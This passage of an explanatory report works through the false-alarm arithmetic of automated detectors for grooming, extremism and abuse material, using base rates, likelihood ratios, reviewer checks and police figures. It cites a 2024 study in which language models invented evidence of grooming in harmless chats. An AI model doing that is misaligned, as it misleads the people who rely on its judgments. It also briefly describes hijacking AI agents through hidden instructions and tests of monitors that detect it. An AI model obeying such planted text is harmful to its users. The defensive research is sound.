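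The models' errors were often in passages with no openly sexual language, where the offender manipulated the child indirectly or used misspellings, abbreviations and emojis. In the decoy chats, 31% of the words were missing from the models' vocabulary, compared with 21% in the chats with real victims.

A companion study by Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, had a model predict the number of tactics directly. The model also made its largest errors on the severe passages, but there it did worst on the chats with real victims. The two studies therefore differ on which kind of chat is hardest, but in both, results varied between the three kinds of chat, which is a reason to distrust recall measured only on decoys. Every passage in both studies came from a grooming chat, so neither measures false alarms. Neither study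 trained a model on decoys and tested it on real victims, which would be the most useful experiment for a provider.

Cook and colleagues are concerned that software that only has to separate grooming from everyday chat may rely too much on sexual words. It would then miss offenders who avoid sexual talk while they build trust, and flag consenting adults and teenagers who use sexual language.

### Language models and harmless chats

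Instead of training a classifier, a provider could ask a general-purpose language model whether a conversation looks like grooming. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus, on eight real conversations, none of which was grooming. Four were between adults, and two of those were explicit and consensual. The other four were between people who both gave their age as under 18, in one case a girl of 17 and a boy of 14, and two of those were sexual. Prosser and Edwards asked about each participant, repeated every question ten times and scored 3,840 answers, half assessing risk and half giving advice.

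All six models sometimes reported a risk that did not exist. In one answer, Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she wanted male approval. Some answers mistook adults for children even though the question gave their ages. A model could also label the same conversation harmless in one run and grooming in the next, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes switched which of the two people it identified as the offender.

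The models did better when Prosser and Edwards asked whether a person was "at risk" than when they asked whether the person was "at risk of online grooming". With the second wording, the models invented more evidence. A provider's detector would have to use something like the second wording, because its purpose is to detect grooming.

Eight conversations are far too few to estimate a false positive rate, and the researchers chose half of them because they were sexual and therefore easy to misjudge. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. Tests of newer models should still include the same kinds of harmless conversation.

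### Propaganda videos and 28 terrorist quotations

The best-known figure for extremism detection comes from the UK Home Office, which announced a tool for recognising Islamic State propaganda videos in February 2018. It said that the tool detected 94% of the propaganda with 99.995% accuracy, and that only 50 of a million randomly chosen videos would need a human check. That suggests a false positive rate of 0.005%. If one video in 10,000 is propaganda, the tool's precision would be about 65%, but if only one in a million is, it would be about 2%. Propaganda from one organisation is also much easier to detect than extremism in private messages, because its videos tend to share logos, music and editing style.

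A test on text gave much worse results. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), Lane, Holmes and colleagues at the British defence company QinetiQ wanted software that could track a person's statements over time and warn analysts when the person seemed to be moving towards terrorism. They collected 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection of quotations. Three colleagues labelled 28 of the quotations as terrorist, 130 as extremist and 681 as centrist.

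One classifier recognised 97% of terrorist quotations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Another, tested on a mix of extremist and centrist quotations, recognised 81% of the extremist ones. If one statement in 10,000 were terrorist, the first classifier would raise about 500 false alarms for each correct flag.

The rate in real use may be even higher than 5%. UK and EU politicians represented the general public, and the words most typical of the centrist quotations were about British politics. The terrorist quotations mentioned the twin towers and other targets of attacks. A classifier could separate the two groups largely by topic, which would not help it correctly classify a worried student's message about the same attacks. Lane and colleagues recognized part of this problem and included Muslim campaigners against violence so that the classifier would not treat any mention of Islam as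 suspicious.

The 97% is uncertain too, since one more missed quotation out of 28 would lower it by almost four percentage points. Single statements are also a poor basis for identifying terrorists, because only about a quarter of the quotations from people the study classed as terrorists were themselves terrorist, and 22% were centrist.

### Disagreement about what is radical

To count false alarms, researchers must decide which flags are wrong. For grooming, they can at least rely on the offender's belief that he was talking to a child, but extremism has no agreed definition. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, note that one study may label a post extremist and another label it harmless. Collecting posts by keyword adds errors. The paper's examples of harmless posts that researchers might wrongly count as extremist include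 a news headline about Islamic State hacking a Swedish radio station and a post encouraging people to pray and read the Qur'an.

In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) measured how well annotators agreed on how radical social media and forum posts were and how strongly the posts called for action. A contractor labelled the posts, then two trained linguists relabelled the French ones and many of the English ones. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for how radical a post was came to 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English. For calls to action, it was 0.43 in French and 0.13 in English.

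A detector learns the opinions of whoever labelled its training data. Riabi and colleagues trained a model on the contractor's labels for calls to action in the French posts. On the same test posts, the model's F1 score was 66 out of 100 against the contractor's own labels, but only 53 against the majority opinion of all three annotators. Some of the false alarms a study counts are therefore disagreements between people, which better software can't remove.

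### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, asks how good a tool must be before its warnings about rare violence are right half the time. His subject is the software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Rearranging the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the answer for any target precision:

required likelihood ratio = (target precision / (1 − target precision)) × ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence)

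If 3% of defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6. COMPAS, one of the best known, had a ratio of 4.3 in data from Florida, so at the same 3% rate only 12% of its "high risk" labels would be correct.

He also proves that recalibration cannot help. Developers often rescale a tool's scores so that, for example, 20% of the people who score 20% go on to offend. As long as the rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, each threshold has an equivalent on the new scale that flags the same people, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

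Pollanen also shows that closer policing of a group can raise its false positive rate. In his example, a tool counts ten risk factors, such as earlier arrests, and two groups have the same rate of violent crime. Among people who would not offend, each factor appears in the records of 15% of the first group and 35% of the second, because the police stop the second group more often. The false positive rate is 1.1% for the first group and 14.8% for the second. At a prevalence of 3%, precision is 64% for the first group and 11% for the second.

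An extremism detector that treats religious vocabulary as a warning sign could produce more false alarms for people who often write about their faith, even if they are no more likely than others to be extremists.

Applied to private messages, the wall is much higher. At one harmful conversation in 10,000, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 for half its flags to be right. The tests described above give these ratios:

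| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines, pooled grooming studies | 74% | about 5.5% | 13 | 0.1% |
| QinetiQ, terrorist quotations | 97% | 5% | 19 | 0.2% |
| SCoRL, grooming chats | 98.6% | 0.48% | 206 | 2% |
| Home Office, propaganda videos | 94% | 0.005% | 18,800 | 65% |

A grooming detector may still be able to reach the ratio of 9,999 that Pollanen's formula requires, but only a test can show whether it does. Courts' tools have to predict a future crime from a criminal record, which contains little information about it. A grooming detector examines a conversation in which the harm is already happening, and that conversation may contain much better evidence. The propaganda tool exceeded the required ratio on the Home Office's figures, and hash matching exceeds it easily.

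### Which harmless conversations are in the test

The false positive rate depends on the harmless examples as much as on the detector. The clearest measurement of this comes from a different field, the detection of hijacked AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment services, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in a message or web page that it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested software that looks for signs of hijacking in records of what agents did. It also reviewed eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None of those evaluations varied that share.

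One of their detectors found 77% of the hijacked sessions. It wrongly flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble an attack. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision depends on which of these it faces:

| Harmless sessions in the test | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
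| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Prevalence, recall and the detector are the same in every row, yet precision varies threefold. The middle row is a weighted average of the other two false positive rates:

false positive rate = (share of hard negatives × rate on hard negatives) + (share of ordinary conversations × rate on ordinary conversations)

A small share of hard negatives can account for most of a messaging service's false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary conversations and 20% of harmless ones that resemble grooming, such as flirting between teenagers. If one harmless conversation in 1,000 resembles grooming, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.03%, and two-thirds of the false alarms come from those conversations. With 90% recall and a prevalence of one in 10,000, precision is 23%. Using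 the false-alarm rate from a test without hard negatives would give 47%, and using the rate from a test in which half the harmless conversations were hard negatives would give 0.09%.

This makes the grooming tests hard to interpret. PAN12's sexual chats between strangers are easily mistaken for grooming, and they are probably much more common there than on a service like WhatsApp, where people mostly write to family, friends and colleagues. SCoRL's 0.48% could therefore overstate false alarms on such a service. But PAN12 has few of the other difficult cases, such as a long and affectionate correspondence between a child and a relative, and its harmless chats are short. Nobody has published a test that shows which effect is larger.

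### Detectors that learn the test set

A detector can also do well on a test for reasons that have nothing to do with the harm. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained read the full text of each session and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 on the data it was built for. On sessions from a different source, the area was 0.52, about the same as guessing. The first set was synthetic, and the detector had learned to recognise the different templates used to generate each kind of session. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary sessions in the training data but in only 5% of the hijacked ones.

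The same mistake is possible with PAN12 because all of its grooming chats come from one website. A detector with an F1 score of 0.99 on PAN12 could have learned the decoys' habits or the slang of the years when they wrote. Testing it on grooming and harmless chats from new sources would show whether it had.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detector from the table above on four subject areas, such as email and banking, and tested it on a fifth. With the same threshold, its false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

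Detectors that use a general-purpose language model may cope better with the change. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a monitor that gives such a model fixed instructions, with no training on either data set. Its area under the curve was 0.93 on the second set. But if only 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 10% of its alerts would have been correct with an open model, and 32% with a commercial one.

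### What zero false alarms can prove

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes at all on the harmless conversations in a test. Its false positive rate could still be above zero, because a larger test might have found some errors. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance drops to 5% when fn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So, with 95% confidence,

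false positive rate < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With PANC's 11,733 normal chats, a perfect score would show only that the false positive rate is below about 0.026%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000 and a recall of 90%, that guarantees a precision of just 26%. The guarantee improves slowly as the test grows:

| Harmless conversations, no false alarms | Highest false positive rate | Lowest precision |
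|---|---|---|
| 690 | 0.43% | 2% |
| 11,733 | 0.026% | 26% |
| 33,000 | 0.009% | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

If the harm occurs in one in a million conversations instead of one in 10,000, the test has to be a hundred times larger to give the same guarantee. The detector would have to process more than three million harmless conversations without a false alarm to show that at least half its flags are right. The QinetiQ test had 811 non-terrorist quotations, so even a perfect result would have guaranteed a precision of only about 2% at one in 10,000. The Home Office would have needed at least 60,000 harmless videos to support its false-alarm figure of 0.005%.

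Thinning the normal chats in the SCoRL test raised the reported precision but made the false positive rate much less certain. By the same rule, 56 false alarms in 11,733 chats mean the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.6%. With the thinned test's four in 690, it could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, but the 11,733 segments are not, because they come from a smaller number of people. A perfect score on them would therefore be weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The calculation also applies only to harmless conversations like those in the test, so a test on 300,000 chats about football would not show how often a detector wrongly flags teenagers who are flirting.

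Measuring recall takes far fewer examples than measuring precision. SCoRL found 68 of 69 grooming chats, so its recall on chats of this kind is almost certainly above 90%. Researchers have put most of their effort into the grooming examples, which are scarce and in some countries illegal to hold. Harmless chats are much easier to collect, and when the harm is rare, their number and variety largely determine how much a test can show about precision.

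## Whether thresholds, human review and targeting make flags reliable

Instead of acting on every flag from a poor detector, a provider can keep only the highest-scoring conversations, check each flag again with other software or a human reviewer, or scan fewer people. Supporters of scanning rely on these steps when they say that low precision at the first stage matters little. All three steps can raise precision a great deal, but how much they raise it on a real service depends on facts that providers have mostly not published.

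### What a higher threshold costs

The detector in the ten-million example finds 900 of 1,000 grooming conversations and raises 99,990 false alarms. If the provider raised the threshold until the false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. The detector would also find fewer grooming conversations, and how many fewer depends on the whole distribution of scores.

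A common simplification is to assume that the scores of grooming and harmless conversations follow bell curves of the same width, with the grooming curve further to the right. If a detector has a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, the centres of the two curves are then 3.61 standard deviations apart (1.28 for the recall plus 2.33 for the false positive rate). Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% requires a threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. That is slightly above the centre of the grooming curve, so recall falls from 90% to a little under 50%.

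| False positive rate | Recall | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 698 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 456 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 256 | 100 | 72% |

The hundredfold cut removes 99% of the false alarms but makes the detector miss 444 more cases of grooming, a trade some people would accept. According to EDRi, Ross Anderson said a message filter needs a false positive rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. At those rates, the detector in the table would miss 54% and 74% of the grooming, respectively. With 10 billion messages a day in the EU, even a rate of 0.001% would send 100,000 harmless messages a day to moderators.

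The bell curves are least reliable at their far ends, and the false positive rate at a very high threshold depends entirely on the far end of the harmless curve. Suppose again that one harmless conversation in 1,000 reads exactly like grooming, which limits precision to 9% at any threshold. The false positive rate then can't be lower than a thousandth of the recall, so to reach 0.01% the provider would have to accept a recall of 10% or less. The same cut in false alarms could lose half of the grooming that the detector finds or nearly nine-tenths, depending on how many look-alikes there are.

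### A second check on the same conversation

A provider could instead keep the low threshold and run a second test on whatever the first one flags. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each test multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. After the first flag, the odds of grooming in the example are 900 to 99,990, or 0.009. A second test with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the odds to 0.45, a precision of 31%.

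Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the flagged grooming cases and wrongly confirms 1.8% of the false alarms. It then passes on 810 true cases and about 1,800 false ones. Its precision matches that of the higher threshold in the table, but it finds 810 cases instead of 456, so a good second check is a better way to raise precision than a stricter first one.

This only works if the ratio of 50 holds for the conversations that the first detector flagged, which are not a random sample. They are the harmless conversations that looked most like grooming to a piece of software, and a second piece of software may well agree. Written out in full, the rule is

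odds after both checks = odds after the first flag × (share of flagged grooming that the second check confirms / share of false alarms that it confirms)

Both shares refer to flagged conversations only. Developers can multiply the ratios from two tests only if the tests' errors are independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first test flagged it.

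If the second check wrongly confirms 18% of the false alarms instead of 1.8%, its likelihood ratio is 5, and the odds that a flag is correct rise only to 0.045. About 18,800 flags remain, of which 810 are true cases, a precision of about 4%.

Even a modest overlap between the errors of two checks can keep precision low. Suppose that, in laboratory tests, a second check confirms 90% of grooming conversations and only 1% of ordinary harmless ones, a ratio of 90. If 19% of the first detector's false alarms, or about 19,000, are harmless conversations that resemble grooming, and the second check confirms 90% of these look-alikes too, it will confirm 18% of all the false alarms. More checks of the same kind would gradually remove the ordinary false alarms but still leave about 19,000 look-alikes for every 900 real cases, so precision could never exceed about 4.5%.

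The roughly 2,300 referrals from hijacked accounts that Wilde describes are an extreme version of this. A second image classifier or a moderator looking at the pictures would have confirmed the flags, because the files really were illegal. Spotting the mistake required a different kind of evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar device.

The most useful second check therefore uses information that the first one ignored. For a text classifier, this could be the age of the account or the number of children it has contacted. All the providers told the European Commission that they combine methods in layers to increase accuracy, but they supplied only combined error figures for all their technologies, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how much the second layer adds.

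### Human reviewers

A human reviewer is also a second check, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose that good reviewers confirm 95% of the real grooming they read and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless conversations, a ratio of 47.5. Of the 100,890 flags in the example, they would confirm 855 real cases and about 2,000 harmless ones, so 70% of the conversations they passed on would be harmless.

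The same reviewers would do far better with a queue in which more of the flags were true. Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of grooming flags in 2024. If that is the flags' true precision, 99.7% of the cases confirmed by reviewers with these error rates would be correct. For Google's hash matches, of which reviewers rejected only 0.54% in 2024, the figure would be about 99.99%. The Commission's statement that human review brings the error rate close to zero is therefore believable for queues like these, but not for one in which one flag in 112 is true. For nine in ten confirmed cases to be right in that queue, reviewers could wrongly confirm no more than about one in 1,050 harmless conversations.

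Whether a friendly adult is grooming a child depends on the adult's intentions, which neither a detector nor a reviewer can see. For extremism, Riabi and colleagues found that even trained linguists often disagree about how radical a post is. Reviewers are also likely to miss some real cases because those cases are rare. In laboratory tests of visual search, people miss more targets when the targets are rare, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred harmless chats in a row has good reason to expect that the next is harmless too. If 99.1% of 100,890 flags are false alarms, a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 99.1% of the time. A company that grades reviewers by their share of correct decisions would rate this reviewer highly, so it would need to add known cases to the queue to notice the problem. Google and Yubo told the European Commission that they assess the quality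 of their reviewers' decisions, but the Commission's report includes no results.

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and trust the software. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not checked the videos, and they admitted the error only after Meister asked. This was a notice to a company about public videos. One case cannot establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that an official report can go out without anyone having looked at the material.

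In the European Commission's 2023 report, Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft said that their reviewers audit samples of the files that hash matching finds, rather than every file. Google said that a person looks at each new image before the company reports it. This division of labour is sensible if hash matching makes few mistakes, but when a company says it uses "human review", it may mean review of a sample.

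ECLAG's defence of the system depends on a second human review. As EDRi quotes it, ECLAG says that analysts at NCMEC or the future EU Centre examine new material after a provider's reviewers do, and that it is "highly unlikely that these two instances misinterpret an image". But the two reviewers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both examine the same picture. If the first can't tell whether the person in it is 17 or 19, the second probably can't either. ECLAG's claim would hold if the mistakes were independent, since two reviewers who each wrongly confirm 2% of harmless images would then both do so for one image in 2,500. EDRi adds that the EU Centre would hold back only manifestly unfounded reports, so it would forward the doubtful ones to the police.

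### Workload and privacy

If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a flagged conversation, reviewing the 100,890 flags in the example takes about 8,400 hours, or a year's work for five people. That is manageable if the ten million conversations are a year's traffic. If they are a day's traffic, the provider needs more than 1,000 reviewers.

Police take longer to check each flag. According to a paper by Levy and Robinson that EDRi cites, Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage 100,000 alerts a year from NCMEC, or about two per person per working day. If the provider in the example sent on all its flags unread, triaging them would occupy a unit of this size for a year, and the unit would find 900 cases.

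Reviewers protect innocent people from a police investigation by reading those people's messages. LinkedIn's reviewers successfully kept the 44 files they rejected in 2021 from going to NCMEC, but a stranger still looked at them.

The order of the checks affects how many harmless conversations people read, though not the final precision. A reviewer who reads every flag in the example reads 99,990 harmless conversations, but only about 1,800 if software with a ratio of 50 checks the flags first. A second automated check can therefore be worth having for privacy, even if reviewers would have caught the same mistakes themselves.

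An appeal is the last chance to correct an error, and it comes after the user has lost the account. According to the European Commission, Google restored 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023 and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024. Yubo restored about 50 after 1,159 appeals in 2023 and none after 31 appeals in 2024. Google and Yubo reported no complaints to a court. Microsoft reversed its decisions on 34 items without receiving any appeals, so it finds some of its mistakes on its own.

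### Scanning fewer people

The measures so far try to improve a queue that is full of false alarms because grooming is so rare. Targeting instead scans groups of conversations where grooming is more common. The next table applies the same detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, to three groups of conversations. The share of grooming in each of the smaller groups is an assumption.

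| What the provider scans | Conversations | Grooming among them | True flags | False alarms | Precision | Share of all grooming found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 million | 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 90% |
| A high-risk part of the service | 500,000 | 500 | 450 | 4,995 | 8.3% | 45% |
| Individual suspects | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% | 9% |

When a detector that was too unreliable to use on the whole service scans only suspects' conversations, nine in ten of its flags are correct. But it misses 910 of the 1,000 cases, 900 of them in conversations the provider never scanned.

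Choosing whom to scan is another check before the detector. Its likelihood ratio is the share of all grooming conversations that fall in the chosen group divided by the share of all harmless conversations that do. This is 50% over 5%, or 10, for the high-risk part of the service and about 1,100 for the suspects. The choice is usually based on evidence other than the text of the messages, such as a complaint or a pattern of contacts, so its errors are less likely to overlap with the detector's.

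High-risk settings may also be harder for the detector. An app on which teenagers meet strangers has more grooming than a family messaging service, but also more flirting, which the detector can mistake for grooming. If the false positive rate in the high-risk half-million were 5% instead of 1%, the detector would raise about 25,000 false alarms there and its precision would be 1.8%, only twice its precision on the whole service.

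Image classifiers used on seized files in North Rhine-Westphalia have an error rate of 5 to 7%, but how often their flags are right depends on where they are used. If one file in ten on a seized device were abuse material and the classifier found 90% of it, about 63% of its flags would be right at an error rate of 6%. Microsoft identifies about one in 366,000 of the files it scans as abuse, and among those files the same classifier would be right once in about 24,000 flags. According to EDRi, Markus Hartmann, who heads the prosecutors' unit in North Rhine-Westphalia, warned the Bundestag in 2023 against using AI to look for unknown criminal content because so many innocent people would come under suspicion.

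Targeting misses offenders whom nobody suspects. A rule that allowed scanning only after suspicion would have prevented the detections behind the rescues that the Commission cites, unless something else had already raised suspicion. No one can say how many children this would affect, because providers do not publish how many of their reports concern people already known to the police.

### Parliament and the Council

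Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported after the negotiating round of 29 September that the European Parliament wants to keep compulsory detection orders but make them as narrow as possible. The negotiators had not settled whether an order should cover individual users, groups of users or parts of a service. Providers that search voluntarily would have to connect to the future EU Centre's database and look only for the known material in it.

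The Council wants to delete the compulsory orders and keep scanning voluntary. On targeting, it says that detections should not fall below the number voluntary scanning achieves now, and it fears they would if providers could monitor only individual users. The table above supports this concern, since even a very well-chosen group of suspects accounts for only a small part of the abuse. But detections are counted in files and reports, many of which are copies of the same pictures, so a fall in detections need not mean an equal fall in the number of children found.

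The compromise under discussion in September would let searches target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Providers would also have to write "search plans", apparently describing their technology and their safeguards against errors. Germany's negotiators had already rejected these plans because they couldn't tell what the term meant.

Parliament would limit scanning to suspects and to known material. Limiting it to suspects improves precision most where the detector is weak and the harm is rare, as with grooming. But limiting it to known material would remove the grooming detectors that targeting could make usable, and leave only hash matching, which hardly needs the extra precision. The case for targeting hash matching therefore depends on privacy, and the arithmetic of rare events adds little to it.

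### The German figures

Both sides cite police data as evidence of how all these stages work together. The most widely quoted figures come from Germany. According to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the federal police (BKA) and the government's abuse commissioner, NCMEC sent the BKA 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025)). The other 99,375, or 48.3%, were not.

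The proportion of relevant reports hardly changes from year to year. In 2023 it was 49.6%, based on 89,336 relevant reports in a parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2025) and a total of 180,287 in the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*. The parliamentary paper describes the proportion as slightly more than half in both years, but the 2023 figure is slightly less than half.

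Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, both called the irrelevant half false reports, and Vogtschmidt said they intrude on the private lives of minors in particular. Counting these reports as false positives would give automated detection a precision of about 50%, but that figure can't be compared with the 0.9% in the example or with Google's 99%, because the police and a provider's reviewer answer different questions.

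BKA staff first decide whether the content of each report is criminally relevant. They then look for anything that points to a place in Germany and could support an investigation, and finally pass the case to the police responsible. Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said in August 2025 that his office had forwarded cases to the state authorities 16,000 times out of the 205,000 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is about 8% of all reports, or 15% of the relevant ones.

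The remaining 92% are probably not all false alarms. Münch also said that 75% of leads end with an identified suspect. If that share applies to the relevant reports, a lack of usable connection data explains only a small part of the drop. Police often receive several reports about one person and combine them into one case, which probably explains much of the rest. However, Münch said that the volume overwhelms his staff.

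In September 2026, members of the far-right AfD asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

### Why police close a report

A report can fail at the police for reasons that have nothing to do with the software that started it. The European Commission's 2023 report lists three that member states gave: the report contained abuse material but too little information to investigate, several reports concerned the same suspect, or the material was exploitative but not criminal under national law. Together with the hijacked accounts and the ordinary mistakes, they look like this:

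| Why police take the report no further | Was the software wrong? |
|---|---|
| The picture is legal in that country | No, if it correctly matched a listed file |
| The report does not lead to an identifiable person | No |
| Other reports already cover the same person or viral video | No |
| Somebody had hijacked the account | Not about the file |
| The picture shows a child playing on a beach | Yes, if a classifier flagged it; if hash matching did, the mistake is probably in the database |

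Criminal relevance does not prove that the detector found abuse, either. German law also covers teenagers who take and share nude pictures of themselves, and the BKA says these cases play a considerable role in the offences it records. A report about a 15-year-old's own picture could pass the BKA's first step, but a critic of scanning would still call it a false alarm.

A higher threshold or a better classifier would not stop reports of pictures that are illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. Those reports would stop if the pictures were removed from the list of hashes used for EU users, which the Commission's staff hope the EU Centre will do. Whether a report results from a detector's mistake or a difference in law, the police receive the person's name and private picture.

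### Ireland and Denmark

An answer from the Irish police breaks the outcomes down further. They received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020 and sorted most of them into categories, which EDRi quotes:

| Category | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IP address of no further use | 940 | 22% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
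| Viral | 333 | 8% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 2% |
| Adult | 51 | 1% |

The categories add up to 3,834, which leaves 358 of the 4,192 referrals unexplained. If the detectors were wrong only about the "not child abuse material" and "adult" referrals, 12% of all referrals were mistakes. If they were wrong about every referral that the police did not mark as child abuse material, 80% were. Most of the difference comes from referrals whose content the police did not or could not judge. An unusable IP address, for example, gives no information about what was in the picture.

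The 12% still counts against the claim that two rounds of checking leave almost no errors. The police gave children on a beach, nudists and topless or adult content as examples of what they do not pursue. These referrals had come through both a provider and NCMEC, though it is possible that nobody at either had looked at some of them. According to EDRi, the Irish police also keep the personal data of people in referrals they have judged not to be abuse material, so clearing an innocent person does not remove them from the files.

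According to the European Commission, NCMEC reports to Denmark rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases the police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. That is a drop from about one case for every three reports to one for every five. Worse reports could explain this, but so could more reports about the same people or a police unit with no time to open more cases. Time is a real constraint in Sweden, where police ran a national operation in 2023 to work through NCMEC reports they had not prioritised, some of them from 2018.

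NCMEC does some of the sorting for the police. In 2022 it classed 49% of reports as "actionable", meaning they contained enough information to start an investigation. The rest lacked information or concerned images that had gone viral. In 2025 it marked over 53,000 of its 21.3 million reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, partly after its staff had read the chats. This triage helps the police find the worst cases first, whatever the precision of the reports overall, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whom companies report.

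A correct match can also flag someone who is no danger to children. Meta found that more than 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as or visually similar to previously reported material, and that copies of six videos made up over half of it. In a sample of 150 accounts, it estimated that 75% of the users had not meant to harm a child and had shared the material out of outrage or as a bad joke. EDRi cites this analysis to argue against using report counts as a measure of abuse.

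### Few of these reports came from grooming detectors

Almost all the cases in the police figures began with pictures and videos. Grooming made up 0.5% of the reports that NCMEC received concerning the EU in 2022, 2.4% in 2023 and 11% in 2024. None of the five companies that reported to the European Commission for 2021 and 2022 gave any data on detecting grooming in text. Meta took action on 6.6 million images and videos in 2022, and it found all of them by matching them with known files.

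If 11% of Germany's reports in 2024 concerned grooming, as in the EU as a whole, that would be about 23,000 reports. Had the BKA dismissed all of them, they would make up less than a quarter of the 99,375 irrelevant reports. Had it dismissed none, the overall share of relevant reports could still be 51.7%. On these figures, the precision for grooming reports could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

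If a company replaced hash matching with a classifier for new images or text, it could not assume that half its reports would still be relevant. The classifier would search for material the police have never seen and have a much higher false positive rate, and the share of relevant reports would depend on the company's threshold and reviewers. For grooming, Yubo's figures are the only published evidence of how reviewers judge automated flags, and the European Commission's report does not track the confirmed cases to the police.

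## Detectors on conversations with AI assistants

People also tell AI assistants about their plans, fears and fantasies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude respectively, run detectors over these conversations and sometimes report users to the police. The arithmetic is the same as for private messages, but the company sees more of the evidence and has more ways to respond to a flag.

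### What the company can see

An assistant has to process a message in order to answer it, so these companies hold the full text of both sides of the conversation. Their detectors can also look for patterns across several conversations that would each seem harmless alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering). A reasoning model can take in context that a simple classifier misses. Even so, if 2% of sessions had been hijacked, most alerts from the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested would have been false when it ran on an open language model.

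An assistant can also ask questions. If a man writes that he wants to kill his brother, the assistant can ask what happened, and his answer may show whether he is angry or planning something. A detector on private messages gets more information only from later messages. But a child who receives a threatening private message can report it, whereas often nobody outside the company sees what a user types to ChatGPT.

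Harmless conversations are also hard to classify. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. A crime novelist may ask for the same details as someone planning a murder, and someone who has just been through a bad divorce may write things he would never say to another person.

### What a flag can lead to

In private messaging, a flag usually leads to a human reviewer. An AI company can first change what the assistant writes, without anyone reading the conversation. OpenAI now has a whole range of responses, some of them announced on 30 October 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026):

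| Response | Who decides | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers more cautiously | Software | A less useful answer |
| ChatGPT ends the chat | Software | The rest of the conversation |
| OpenAI pauses the account after several ended chats | Not stated in the announcement | Access for a while |
| OpenAI bans the account | Human reviewers | The account, unless an appeal succeeds |
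| OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents | Software and human reviewers | Some privacy within the family |
| OpenAI tells the police | Human reviewers, with mental health experts for difficult cases | A police visit, or an arrest |

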